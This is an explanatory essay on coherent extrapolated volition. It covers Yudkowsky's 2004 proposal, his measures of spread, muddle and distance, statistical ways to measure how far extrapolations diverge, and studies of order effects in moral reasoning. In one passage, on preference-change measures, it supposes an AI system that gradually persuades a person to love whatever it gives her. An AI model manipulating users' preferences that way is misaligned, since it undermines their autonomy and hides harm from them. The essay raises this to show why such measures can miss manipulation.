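# Extrapolated volitions that do not converge: measuring the spread and leaving options open

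## Extrapolated volition and the three ways it can fail to give a clear answer

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were closer to the person they hope to be. Similar ideas appeared earlier in moral philosophy. According to LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition, the closest include the reflective equilibrium of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which a thinker adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. The page, part of a forum and reference wiki on rationality and artificial intelligence, also lists the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which tie a person's good to what a fully informed version of that person would want for them.

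Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea into AI safety in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what a superintelligence (a machine far better than people at achieving its goals) should do if somebody had worked out how to give it goals. He proposed that it should act on whatever humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on, and called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

Extrapolating someone's wishes may not give a single answer. A person who reads and argues for twenty years may end up a pacifist, but might have become a soldier with a different teacher in the third year. The same could happen to a whole species. Yudkowsky knew this, and he wanted the machine to measure how much the possible answers differ and to leave options open where they do not converge. Whether that could work depends on exactly what varies, and between what, so these terms need defining first.

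### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Fred's *decision* is box A, though in an obvious sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what a person would want if their mistakes were corrected.

He gives four descriptions of what goes wrong when a helper hands over box A. First, Fred will be disappointed, and would have been happier with B. Second, he will look back and wish he had picked B, which would have left him content. Third, he wanted the box with the diamond, and only guessed that it was A. Fourth, knowing one plain fact would have changed his choice. All four descriptions favor box B, which is largely why the example feels so easy. In other cases, they can favor different choices. A man who asks whether his late father was proud of him may be happier with a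 comforting lie, though he would never choose it if he knew it was a lie. Anyone who wants to extrapolate the man's volition has to decide which of the four descriptions to follow.

Yudkowsky called the rule that makes that decision the "dynamic". It takes a person as they are, adds whatever else the machine knows, and computes what the person would want under better conditions. *Extrapolation procedure* is a plainer name for it. A helper cannot observe a person's volition directly, so it needs such a rule, but a bad rule still returns an answer. Yudkowsky imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

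A harder question for Fred is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. (Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence with goals that are good for people.) In this example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. Before he could respond, he would need years of schooling, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. By then there would be many possible Freds, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them as himself. Yudkowsky expects that the Freds in different Everett branches, the parallel histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics allows, would probably write different AIs.

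A *run* is one complete course of an extrapolation, with its chance events, the order of its arguments and the choice of procedure all fixed. Changing any of these gives a different run, which may reach a different result.

Some of Fred's wishes apply to the hard question even before he is taught anything. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. So a volition can be unsettled on most of a question and still be quite firm on part of it.

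### The 2004 formula, phrase by phrase

Yudkowsky described CEV, in what he called poetic terms, as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...". These phrases describe changes to people. The rest of the formula covers which results the machine should act on and who decides how the extrapolation works.

The case of Fred and the boxes illustrates knowing more. We supply the missing fact and see which box he picks. Even here, no fact about the boxes would settle what to do for Fred if he flatly refused to consider that the diamond might be in B, refused to discuss what should happen if he were wrong, and would still be indignant to find A empty.

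The example of "thinking faster" is a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, they would predictably find and prefer a neat method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking better, even by adding neurons. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, points out that knowing more and thinking faster presuppose accuracy and competence, which people can already check against the world, as Fred can by opening the boxes. CEV's final output allows no such check, so Fred could not test a conclusion about whom he ought to have become in the same way.

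Yudkowsky illustrates what it means to become more the people we wished we were with the story of Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. A machine that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. In the extrapolation, his hope to be free of hatred gets stronger over the years, even after he realizes that celestial beings are a myth. With his hatred reduced, Fred is horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

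This attractive conclusion depends on the choice of which part of Fred to adjust. The procedure weakened his hatred and left his moral belief alone, on the basis of Fred's own view of himself. If Fred had instead admired vengeance and felt ashamed of his scruples, the same procedure would have weakened his scruples.

Extrapolation also includes growing up farther together. People change by living with others, and Yudkowsky hoped that some of this makes them nicer. He did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. The procedure may leave out social influences that people would judge not worth following, and his example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. He conceded that predicting social interaction is probably intractable, though in his view no more so than predicting a single person. He gives this as his reason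 for speaking only of *predictable* extrapolations and of calculating the spread.

Two further phrases limit what the machine may act on. It should act only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", because some of humanity's futures depend on decisions that humanity has not made yet, and the machine should leave those decisions to us. It should also act only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". The second condition is not a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference in 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10 percent.

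The formula ends by applying to itself. CEV is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the procedure checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what his desires add up to. It is also to be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky took as permission for the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. This sounds circular, because people's wiser selves would have to decide what wisdom is. Yudkowsky replies that the procedure can approach the answer in rounds without assuming it. Asking which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser assumes a definition, so you ask instead which one you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You then put the same question to the person who results, and repeat until the answer stops changing. This removes the circularity but does not guarantee that every starting point leads to the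 same answer.

Yudkowsky expected these changes to make people agree more. Many disagreements, he wrote, come from different guesses about simple facts, which more knowledge would remove, or from poor solutions to problems, which better thinking would improve. Others come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish to be. A commenter in the forum thread *CEV* expected the reverse, and argued that people's ideas of who they would like to be differ far more than their actual lives do, because reality does not constrain those ideas. Coherence would then get harder the further one extrapolates. The two largely agree about facts but disagree about ideals, and Yudkowsky gave reasons for his expectation but no data.

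### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three quantities for describing an extrapolated volition, and explained two of them with a banana.

*Spread* is the range of outcomes that an extrapolation could probably reach from the same starting point. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread on the question. If there is a 30 percent chance that you will want one, there is spread, even if the machine can calculate that probability exactly, because both outcomes are still possible.

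Yudkowsky lists several possible sources of the 30 percent: quantum randomness, facts the machine does not know, and calculations too long to carry out. Better information narrows the spread that comes from unknown facts, and more computing power may narrow the spread from long calculations, but neither reduces the spread from quantum randomness. He accepts that because of quantum uncertainty there may be no definite answer even in principle, so he describes the machine as extrapolating a range of possibilities rather than a single answer.

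*Muddle* is contradiction within a volition. Suppose you would not want a banana if you got it, but would complain that you wanted it if you didn't. A machine might predict this with certainty in every run, so the spread could be zero even though there would be no good way to serve you.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article by Yudkowsky on the explanatory site Arbital, gives a more realistic case. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Whichever slice they have, they would prefer another. One could offer all three at once and see which they take, find out which they would enjoy most, or let them pick their own toppings and only make sure that nothing on offer is poisonous. One could also ask what they would want done after learning that their preferences are circular, but Yudkowsky concedes that the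 answer might vary wildly with how the circularity is explained to them. If so, extrapolating one person with inconsistent preferences produces a spread of several consistent versions of that person, with no basis yet for choosing between them.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to your present self. Yudkowsky also uses the term to cover how firm the steps leading to that volition were. Your actual decision has zero distance. At short distance, you would readily agree after an explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which the volition would seem obvious; Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder here. At long distance, your present self would find the volition completely incomprehensible, which he distinguishes from finding it outrageous. A distant volition can still be free of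 spread and muddle, since every possible future Fred might want the same thing for the same consistent reasons even if today's Fred could not understand it.

Yudkowsky strictly limited how far people may extrapolate for each other and reserved longer distances for machines. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter for any human helper, since people are bad at such predictions and much too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky notes that society makes exceptions, such as parents with their children.

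He called the three quantities "ad hoc" and wrote that more elegant first principles would probably replace them. He gave no formula or units for any of them. They work well for sorting the ways in which an extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer, but anyone who wants to say that one spread is twice as wide as another needs a numerical measure from somewhere else.

The three also affect each other. Most clearly, the wish to be a better person can widen spread. Someone might be unable to decide what kind of person to become, perhaps torn between a contemplative life and a large family. Each choice brings its own wishes about where to live, what work to do and whom to spend time with. Yudkowsky says that hundreds or millions of decisions might depend on such an uncertainty. For this person, a procedure that takes the wish for self-improvement seriously widens the spread, because it makes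 their other wishes depend on a question they have not settled.

Extrapolation can also narrow the spread. In Yudkowsky's example, you are undecided today between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City, but if you were a nicer person, you would predictably move to Australia. This reduces two possible outcomes to one but increases the distance, because you now have to be persuaded of a move you had not considered. You have to do the extrapolation to find out whether the phrase widens or narrows the spread for a given person on a given question.

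### Agreement between runs and agreement between people

Discussions of CEV often treat convergence and coherence as the same thing, but either can occur without the other. *Convergence* means that different runs of the extrapolation, following different courses of reflection, end in the same answer. *Coherence* means that different people's extrapolated volitions support each other and meet no strong opposition.

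| | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs end alike** | In every run, nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips. | In every run, the same two peoples hate each other, and each wants the other to lose. |
| **Runs end differently** | In one run everyone agrees to abolish private property; in another everyone agrees to keep it. | In any one run people want different pizza toppings, and who wants which changes from run to run. |

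The paperclips and the pizza are Arbital's examples. The hatreds come from the 2004 essay, where Yudkowsky mentions Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. He argued that such wishes cancel because each side's wish is aimed against the other's, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. He hoped that extrapolation would leave more of the love than of the hatred. The cell in the table describes what happens if it does not, and the hatreds prove as durable as people's other traits.

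One of his numerical examples involves both kinds of agreement. A machine working from an approximate model might be 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of humanity agreeing on some proposition. The 99 percent confidence and the narrow range measure how predictable the extrapolation is, while the figure of around 80 percent measures how much people agree. A machine could be just as confident that humanity would split evenly, in which case the extrapolation would be predictable but not coherent.

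The cell at the bottom left is the easiest to overlook. Its private property example is invented, though Yudkowsky does list the abandonment of private property among the things a future humanity might come to accept. He also saw that such a case could arise if different reasonable definitions of volition, each allowed to revise itself, settled into different *attractors* (sets of values in which many runs end). They might instead all end in about the same place, and he did not claim to know which would happen. He thought something minor could cause a difference, such as a bird chirping at the programmers' window or a few lines from an anime character.

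Growing up farther together may even make this cell more likely, because it could raise coherence while lowering convergence. People who argue with each other for a long time tend to influence each other's views, which produces agreement within a run. But the view they end up sharing may still depend on who spoke first, or on who happened to be persuasive that year. This is called path dependence, where an outcome depends on the order of the events or arguments that led to it.

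Disagreement between runs is a different problem from disagreement between people. Suppose a machine extrapolates the volitions of two populations of ten people, running each extrapolation twice. In the first population, all ten choose X in one run and Y in the other. In the second, the same five people choose X in both runs and the other five choose Y. Pooled across runs, each population gives ten votes for X and ten for Y. The second population has an ordinary political problem, with two camps that could bargain, take turns or live apart. The first has no opposing camps, because everyone agrees within each run, but the machine has no reason to act on one run rather than the other. If it computed only one run, the result would be unanimous and the problem would not show up.

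Yudkowsky defines coherence more narrowly than the table does. He requires strong agreement between many volitions that are themselves "unmuddled and unspread" on the point in question, with no strong disagreement. Coherence increases when more people agree, when their feelings are stronger, or when the philosophy behind those feelings is more settled. Opposition reduces it, though muddled opposition reduces it less. By this definition, only the top-left cell counts as coherent. This standard is sensible for a machine about to act, but it is less useful for working out why a machine cannot act, because it doesn't distinguish a divided humanity from an undecided one.

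### The standing of the proposal

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a procedure for asking people which procedure they would want next. Their answer might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, or something that is not an AI. The programmers therefore needed only a satisfactory start, from which humanity's volition could find the optimal version. An imperfect start does no harm if different satisfactory starts would all lead, through revision, to the same end result. Otherwise, the programmers' first choice settles a great deal, even if they did not intend it to.

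He dated the essay May 2004, predicted that it would be obsolete by late June, and then added that it had taken two days. He had confused a starting procedure with a description of a "Nice Place To Live" that such a procedure might produce. He now thought that his rules for how much action a given level of agreement should permit belonged mainly to the description. In a starting procedure, they could demand unrealistic unanimity before anyone could improve on the programmers' first attempt. He deliberately left the confusion in the published text and remarked that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He revised his view of the weighing rules but did not withdraw the instruction to compute the spread, which appears again in the questions and answers at the end of the essay.

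Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented extrapolated volition afresh as an approach to machine ethics, but still had to devote space to the parts that were underspecified or uncertain.

By the time of the Arbital page, Yudkowsky had moved CEV further into the future. There he proposes it as a target for an extremely advanced artificial general intelligence, and only if the builders are extremely confident that they can align such a system with something very complicated. He explicitly rules it out for the first AGI, which should be a "Task AGI" that carries out some bounded piece of work. CEV would have the machine pursue an open-ended mission on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited job. The goal also refers to itself, and terms like "know more" already involve values that somebody would first have to teach the machine. CEV is meant to be something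 everyone in a project could agree in advance to try after the Task AGI.

A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 is even less favorable to CEV. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out a flaw in one way of combining people's volitions, a bargaining scheme that starts from giving each participant a random chance of becoming dictator. Under that scheme, a small minority who truly wanted to harm everyone else could extort the whole future in exchange for not doing so. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of ordinary intelligence to try implementing anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

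Recent work on alignment mostly defines itself against CEV. *Position* objects that CEV still judges correctness by what humanity would want, so using it requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. The paper prefers a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no volition may override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV among its precursors and shares its concern with what is good for people. But it does not assume that human flourishing can "be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint", and targets a messier world of many actors with many goals.

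## How to measure divergence between runs

Yudkowsky said the machine should compute the spread but gave no formula for it. The closest he came to a method is a remark in his questions and answers about "figuring it both ways and computing the spread", which means doing the extrapolation twice with something changed and seeing whether the answer changes too. Anything more exact is a reconstruction that he has not endorsed. The measures used here come from statistics and information theory, and the worked examples are invented unless attributed to him.

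### What can vary from one run to the next

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to approximate an ideal process in which somebody inserts new knowledge into your mind, has you think for a year, lets you grow up for fifty years, and then asks your opinion. If the machine could run this process repeatedly from the same starting point, five things might make the answers differ.

One source of divergence is physical chance, which Yudkowsky thought no amount of computing power could remove. He allowed an exception for people whose minds run on hardware sealed off from any measurement of the outside world. Even then, he thought nobody could extrapolate humanity perfectly before running the process.

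The machine's model of your mind may also be too rough to include facts such as how you took your father's death or which of two friends you trust more. Yudkowsky thought that most of these fine details might just add to the spread, or might vary so much between people that they don't affect what humanity wants.

Runs may also diverge because some calculations are too long to finish. Quantum events aside, the first day of a life determines the next fifty years, step by step. But a machine that cannot compute every step has to take shortcuts, and different shortcuts may lead to different results.

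Runs can also differ in the order of the arguments. Ten arguments can be presented in 3,628,800 different orders, and someone who hears the case for vengeance before the case for mercy may weigh both differently from someone who hears them in the reverse order. The phrase "knew more" does not specify which order is right.

Finally, somebody has to choose the extrapolation procedure. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change a person's mind, such as rotating spiral patterns that hack the brain. A moving funeral speech is harder to classify than a spiral, and two procedures that classify it differently may end in different places. The order of steps can also change the result. A commenter in the forum thread *CEV* thought it better to construct humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolate it, instead of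 extrapolating each person and then looking for agreement. But a machine that starts by setting aside everything people disagree about today may discard beliefs that would have led each of them separately to a common view.

Even the program's random seed, the number from which it generates its random choices, could affect the answer. The seed has nothing to do with anybody's values, so if changing it changes the answer, people's values alone did not produce that answer.

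### Separating ignorance from openness

Yudkowsky gives the example of a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty could come from missing information, if your wish depends on a potassium shortage that the machine has not checked for, or from an outcome that is still open, if your wish depends on a quantum event tonight.

The machine can be uncertain both about your current state and about future events that affect what you will want. Suppose there is an even chance that you are short of potassium. If you are, you will want the banana with probability 0.6, depending on tonight's event. If you are not, you won't want it. The overall chance that you will want it is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. Two runs drawn from the machine's predictions disagree when you want the banana in only one of them, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

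Now the machine tests your blood. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 if you are short of potassium and never disagree if you are not, so the average is 0.24. Of the original 0.42, 0.18 came from ignorance, which the test removes, and the remaining 0.24 is open.

A machine could use the same method on other sources of variation. It would fix one unknown fact at a given value, do many runs, and record how often they disagree, then change the value and repeat. Any disagreement that remains while the fact is fixed must come from something else. Disagreement caused by unknown facts or unfinished calculations reflects ignorance, and disagreement caused by physical chance reflects openness. Disagreement caused by the order of arguments or the choice of procedure reflects neither. For example, no test can reveal the correct order in which to hear about vengeance and mercy, so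 someone has to choose the order unless the person's own wishes determine it.

On the view that Arbital sets out, there is no openness. What is right for a given person at a given moment is a "logical constant", the result of running the extrapolation process on that person. We are uncertain about it only because we cannot run the process. Similarly, if there are six apples on a table, there are six whether or not anyone looks. All spread would then come from ignorance, and would shrink as the machine learned and calculated more.

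This is hard to reconcile with the 2004 essay, which allows that there may be no definite answer even in principle. The two are consistent only if the process is a fully specified function, with every rule, every order of arguments and every random choice written into it. A process that contains a random draw has no single output. Its list of possible outputs, with their probabilities, could still be called a constant, but a perfect copy of that list would not determine whether a machine should bring the banana.

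### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the machine has reduced its ignorance as far as it can, and a woman's runs still end in three attractors. She becomes a pacifist in 50 percent of the runs, a soldier in 30 percent, and a hermit in 20 percent.

The simplest measure of her spread is the chance that two independent runs disagree. Both end in pacifism with probability 0.5² = 0.25, both in soldiering with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and both in a hermitage with probability 0.2² = 0.04. They agree with probability 0.38, so they disagree with probability 0.62. This figure is zero when every run ends the same way, and approaches 1 as the number of equally likely endings grows.

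*Entropy* measures how much information you gain, on average, by learning how a run ended. An outcome with probability p gives you log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes give you more. Here pacifism (probability 0.5) gives 1 bit, soldiering (0.3) gives 1.74 and the hermitage (0.2) gives 2.32. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely outcomes.

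Bits are hard to picture, but raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts them into an *effective number of outcomes*. Here the result is 2.8, so the woman's future is as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely lives. The number is slightly below three because her three lives are not equally likely. Ecologists count the species in a forest this way. Political scientists count the parties in a parliament similarly, but they often start from the chance of agreement, which would give 1/0.38 = 2.6 for the woman. The entropy figure is a little higher because entropy gives rare outcomes more weight.

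Yudkowsky also used bits to measure the programmers' influence. He thought that if the extrapolation turned out badly, they should have at least three tries at defining it, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future", which is the entropy of three equally likely options. He warned against flipping through sixteen definitions, which would be 4 bits. The woman's spread is almost as large as the programmers' 1.6 bits.

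All of these figures depend on what counts as the same outcome. Suppose half of the pacifists also become vegetarians. If vegetarian pacifism is listed separately, there are four attractors, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.99 bits, even though nothing about the woman has changed. Finer distinctions would raise the entropy further, since two versions of a person will never agree about everything after fifty years of reflection. Entropy is therefore meaningful only for a stated question with a stated list of answers, not for a person's volition as a whole.

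### How much the differences matter

Counting outcomes doesn't measure how different they are. Suppose each run ends with a ranking of four public goals: longer lives, wilderness, space travel and art. The *Kendall distance* between two of these rankings is the number of pairs of goals, out of six, that they put in opposite orders. (It is unrelated to Yudkowsky's distance.) *Kendall's tau* converts this number into a score from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

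In half of the runs, the order is longer lives, wilderness, space travel, art. In 30 percent, longer lives and wilderness swap places. In the other 20 percent, space travel moves up to first place and the rest keep their original order. On average, two independent runs order 18 percent of the pairs differently and have a tau of 0.65.

Suppose only the last group changes, so that 20 percent of the runs reverse the original order and put art first. Two runs then disagree on 35 percent of the pairs on average, and the average tau falls to 0.30. The three groups still have three different favorites, so the entropy is still 1.49 bits and the chance that two runs have different favorites is still 0.62. Neither of those two figures reflects how much further apart the rankings have moved.

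But the Kendall distance counts every pair equally, so swapping art and space travel counts as much as swapping survival and extinction. For a machine that has to act, it matters more how bad one run's answer is by another run's standards.

*Expected cross-loss* measures how bad, on average, the person who comes out of one run would find the result of another, independent run. It is the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × L(i, j) over all i and j, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of attractors i and j, and L(i, j) is how bad result j is for someone who ended in attractor i. If two runs give the same result, the loss for that pair is zero.

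Suppose a man's runs end in mushrooms, onions or pineapple on his pizza, with the same probabilities as the woman's pacifism, soldiering and hermitage. The wrong topping harms him by 1 unit, and the wrong way of life harms her by 100.

| Measure | His pizza | Her way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two runs disagree | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Effective number of outcomes | 2.8 | 2.8 |
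| Expected cross-loss | 0.62 | 62 |

Only the last row distinguishes a trivial divergence from a grave one. On Arbital, Yudkowsky made this distinction without numbers by contrasting pizza toppings with paperclips. He saw no reason for a machine to interfere with the toppings, but if people's volitions disagreed about the paperclips, he would suspect that the programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate them.

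Cross-loss can be high even when entropy is very low. If 99 percent of runs end one way and 1 percent another, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. But if each mismatch has a loss of 10,000, the expected cross-loss is 198.

The losses can also differ by direction. The pacifist might find a soldier's life monstrous, a loss of 100, while the soldier considers a pacifist's life a waste, a loss of 10. The average of 55 doesn't show which mistake is worse, so a machine should keep the separate losses as well as the average.

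The weak point of this measure is that there is no obvious way to compare 100 units of the pacifist's horror with 100 units of the soldier's. One could ask how many years of healthy life each would give up to avoid the other's fate, but they may disagree about what a year of life is worth. Setting the worst outcome in every run at 100 would keep a fanatic in one run from dominating the total by assigning enormous losses to everything she opposes, but it would also inflate the complaints of a hermit who finds nothing very bad. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare how much different people gain or lose, and it is no easier when those people are one woman's possible future selves. A cross-loss figure is most useful when the stakes differ enormously, as between pizza and war, because no reasonable choice of units would reverse the comparison.

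*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change their users' preferences, defines a related measure of how dissatisfied a person is with the course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with. Her dissatisfaction is high if she thinks some readily available change would have made things better, and designers set a level they will tolerate. But under this measure, each run is judged by the person who comes out of it. If an AI system gradually persuaded her to love whatever it gave her, her dissatisfaction would be close to zero. With cross-loss, the version of her from another run, where things went differently, judges the outcome, and she might be appalled. Cross-loss would miss the problem only if every run ended in the same persuasion.

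### Runs that settle on different values

Someone who reflects for a long time may find that her opinions change less and less. An old model from probability theory shows why this isn't a sign of convergence.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same color. You repeat this forever. We can think of the balls as a person's reasons for a red or a blue way of life. Each time she dwells on one reason, she finds another for the same way of life.

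This is *Pólya's urn*. In every run, the share of red balls settles down to a fixed value, but that value is random, and with this starting point it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Pemantle (2007) writes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation to understand this, that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it, and that economists call it "lock-in".

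A single run can look stable even when separate runs end far apart. If an urn is half red after 1,000 draws, its final share of red will typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%. Yet the final shares of two separate urns differ by 33 points on average. A person living through one run would see her views become steadier every year, with no hint that she might have settled on different ones.

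Early chance events matter most. If you draw a red ball first, red ends up in the majority in three quarters of runs, and if the first three are red, in fifteen sixteenths. A red first draw raises red's expected final share from 50 percent to 67 percent. Leaving the first 99 draws to chance and forcing the hundredth to be red would raise it only to about 50.5 percent.

Still, this is a mild form of path dependence. As Pemantle explains, the probability of a sequence of draws depends on how many balls of each color come up, not on their order. Red, blue, blue is as likely as blue, blue, red, and both leave the urn with the same contents. He calls this property a stroke of luck. Arguments are unlikely to have it, because hearing one can change what the next one means.

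Once you know an urn's final share, its draws look exactly like tosses of a coin with that bias. Somebody who sees the record of only one run therefore cannot tell whether the urn could have gone differently or whether the bias was there from the beginning. Similarly, we cannot learn how wide the spread was from the moral development of one person or one civilization.

A small change to the rules removes the spread. In *Friedman's urn*, each draw adds balls of both the color you drew and the other color. The share of red then always ends at one half, even if you add 1,000 balls of the color you drew and only one of the other. A person who gives even slight credit to the opposing side each time would end up balanced, whatever happened to her first.

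Convergence might take a long time, though. After one draw with those numbers, the urn contains 1,001 balls of one color and 2 of the other. Halving this imbalance, on average, would take more than 10^150 draws. No person or civilization will ever finish that much reflection, so in practice the first draw decides the result, even though the theorem is true. Anyone relying on a proof that reflection converges also needs to know how fast it converges.

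Measuring spread thus takes many runs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the hermit at least once, the machine needs 14 runs. For an attractor that only 1 percent of runs reach, it needs 299. Running that many simulations can be a serious problem, because Yudkowsky worried about simulations so detailed that they become people. He wrote that a rule against such simulations might limit how accurately the machine could predict individuals. It might also bias the results systematically, or prevent the machine from extrapolating what people would decide about certain moral questions, such as which simulations are sentient. Systematic bias is a particular problem for measuring spread because it pushes every run in the same direction, so the runs could all be wrong while every measure of spread is low.

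### Whether a population is easier to predict than a person

Yudkowsky hoped to avoid some of these difficulties by predicting humanity rather than individuals. He thought it was impossible, or at least saw no way, to predict that you will walk into a particular barbershop five years from now. But he thought some of humanity's volitions might be much easier to predict than yours, and that this could be enough for what he called emergency first aid. His example was a machine that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposition.

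In a simple model, each person agrees with probability p = 0.8 in any given run. Two runs then give different answers for the same person 32 percent of the time, so individuals are quite hard to predict. The variance of a person's answer, counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, is p(1−p) = 0.16.

If N people vary independently, their chance deviations tend to cancel, and the variance of the share who agree is 0.16/N. A 99 percent range extends about 2.58 standard deviations to each side. Keeping each side within two percentage points requires N to be at least 0.16 × (2.58/0.02)², or about 2,650, the population of a small town. For eight billion people, the range would extend only about a thousandth of a percentage point to each side, so the range in Yudkowsky's example would be far too wide.

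That result relies entirely on independence. Suppose instead that people's answers are correlated across runs, so that in the runs where Ann agrees, Ben is slightly more likely to agree too. If the average correlation between two people is r, the variance of the share becomes

p(1−p)[r + (1−r)/N].

As N grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero but r remains, so the variance never falls below p(1−p)r. In the normal approximation, the 99 percent range stays within two points only if r is below about 0.0004. If r is higher, the claim fails for a population of any size.

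A very large population with correlation r is only as predictable as 1/r independent people. This table shows how correlation affects the share who agree.

| Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent people | 99 percent range | Chance of landing between 78 and 82 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 2,500 | 77.9 to 82.1 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 76.7 to 83.3 percent | 89 percent |
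| 0.01 | 100 | 69.7 to 90.3 percent | 38 percent |

With a correlation of 0.01 between people's answers, learning that Ann agrees raises your estimate of the chance that Ben agrees only from 80 percent to 80.2 percent. But if every pair of people is correlated this much, the share of eight billion people who agree is no more predictable than the share of a hundred independent people.

It helps Yudkowsky's claim that r is an average over all pairs of people, and most pairs never meet. If humanity lived in isolated villages of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.5 between fellow villagers, the average correlation across the planet would be less than one in ten million, and his claim would easily hold. Close families and tight communities therefore don't threaten the claim by themselves, but influences that reach a large part of humanity at once do. If the world consisted of 200 equal countries that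 developed independently, a correlation of 0.075 between fellow citizens would reach the limit.

Growing up farther together seems likely to produce such influences. Pólya's urn is an extreme model of the result, in which each draw represents a person who adopts one of the views already around her, with probability proportional to how common it is. The correlation between any two people is then one third, so the overall split of views among a billion such people is as hard to predict as the split among three people who think independently.

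The choice of procedure affects everyone too. Suppose two reasonable procedures are equally likely, and 80 percent of people agree under one and 60 percent under the other. Even if people vary independently under each procedure, the difference between procedures creates an average correlation of about 0.05, over a hundred times the limit.

The machine's own mistakes can have the same effect. If it uses one model of human psychology for everybody, and that model overstates how quickly hatred fades, it will be wrong about billions of people in the same direction. Adding more people to the calculation does not cancel this error, so Yudkowsky's 99 percent has to account for the chance that the model is mistaken.

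Less precise predictions are much more reliable. With an expected share of 80 percent and a correlation of 0.05, the actual share might easily be 70 or 90 percent, but the chance that a majority agrees is still above 99 percent. This supports Yudkowsky's more modest suggestion that even a very crude model might correctly predict some of what humanity wants. He guessed that people's volitions would be most likely to converge where the need was most obvious, and on those questions a large majority leaves room for error. When opinion is closely divided, even a small correlation can make the prediction wrong. If the expected share is 52 percent, a correlation of 0.01 leaves about one chance in three that the majority will be on the other side.

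## Experiments and simulations on whether reflection converges

Measuring spread requires running the same extrapolation many times, and nobody has completed even one run. But researchers have tested parts of the process. Psychologists have changed the order in which people meet moral cases, philosophers have programmed simple agents that reflect until their views stop changing, and political scientists have surveyed citizens before and after long discussions. Each kind of study varies only one or two of the factors that could make runs differ.

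### The order of moral cases

An experimenter cannot test the same person on two orders of the same arguments, because by the second test the person has already heard them. Experimenters therefore usually assign people to one order or the other at random and compare the groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of moral cases affects the judgments of professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair of cases came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. You can save them by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person (Switch), or by shoving one person into its path (Push). Other pairs compared a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely, or harming someone with failing to help. The order affected all three groups' judgments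 by similar amounts.

The philosophers' general principles shifted too. Of those who saw Switch first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. This is probably because most people condemn Push in either order, while their opinion of Switch is easier to change. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch the same way, so they need no principle to distinguish the two. People who have already approved of Switch still condemn Push, and they can use the doctrine to explain the difference. If so, trying to be consistent, which reflection is supposed to encourage, would let the order of the cases affect people's general principles as well as their judgment of a single case.

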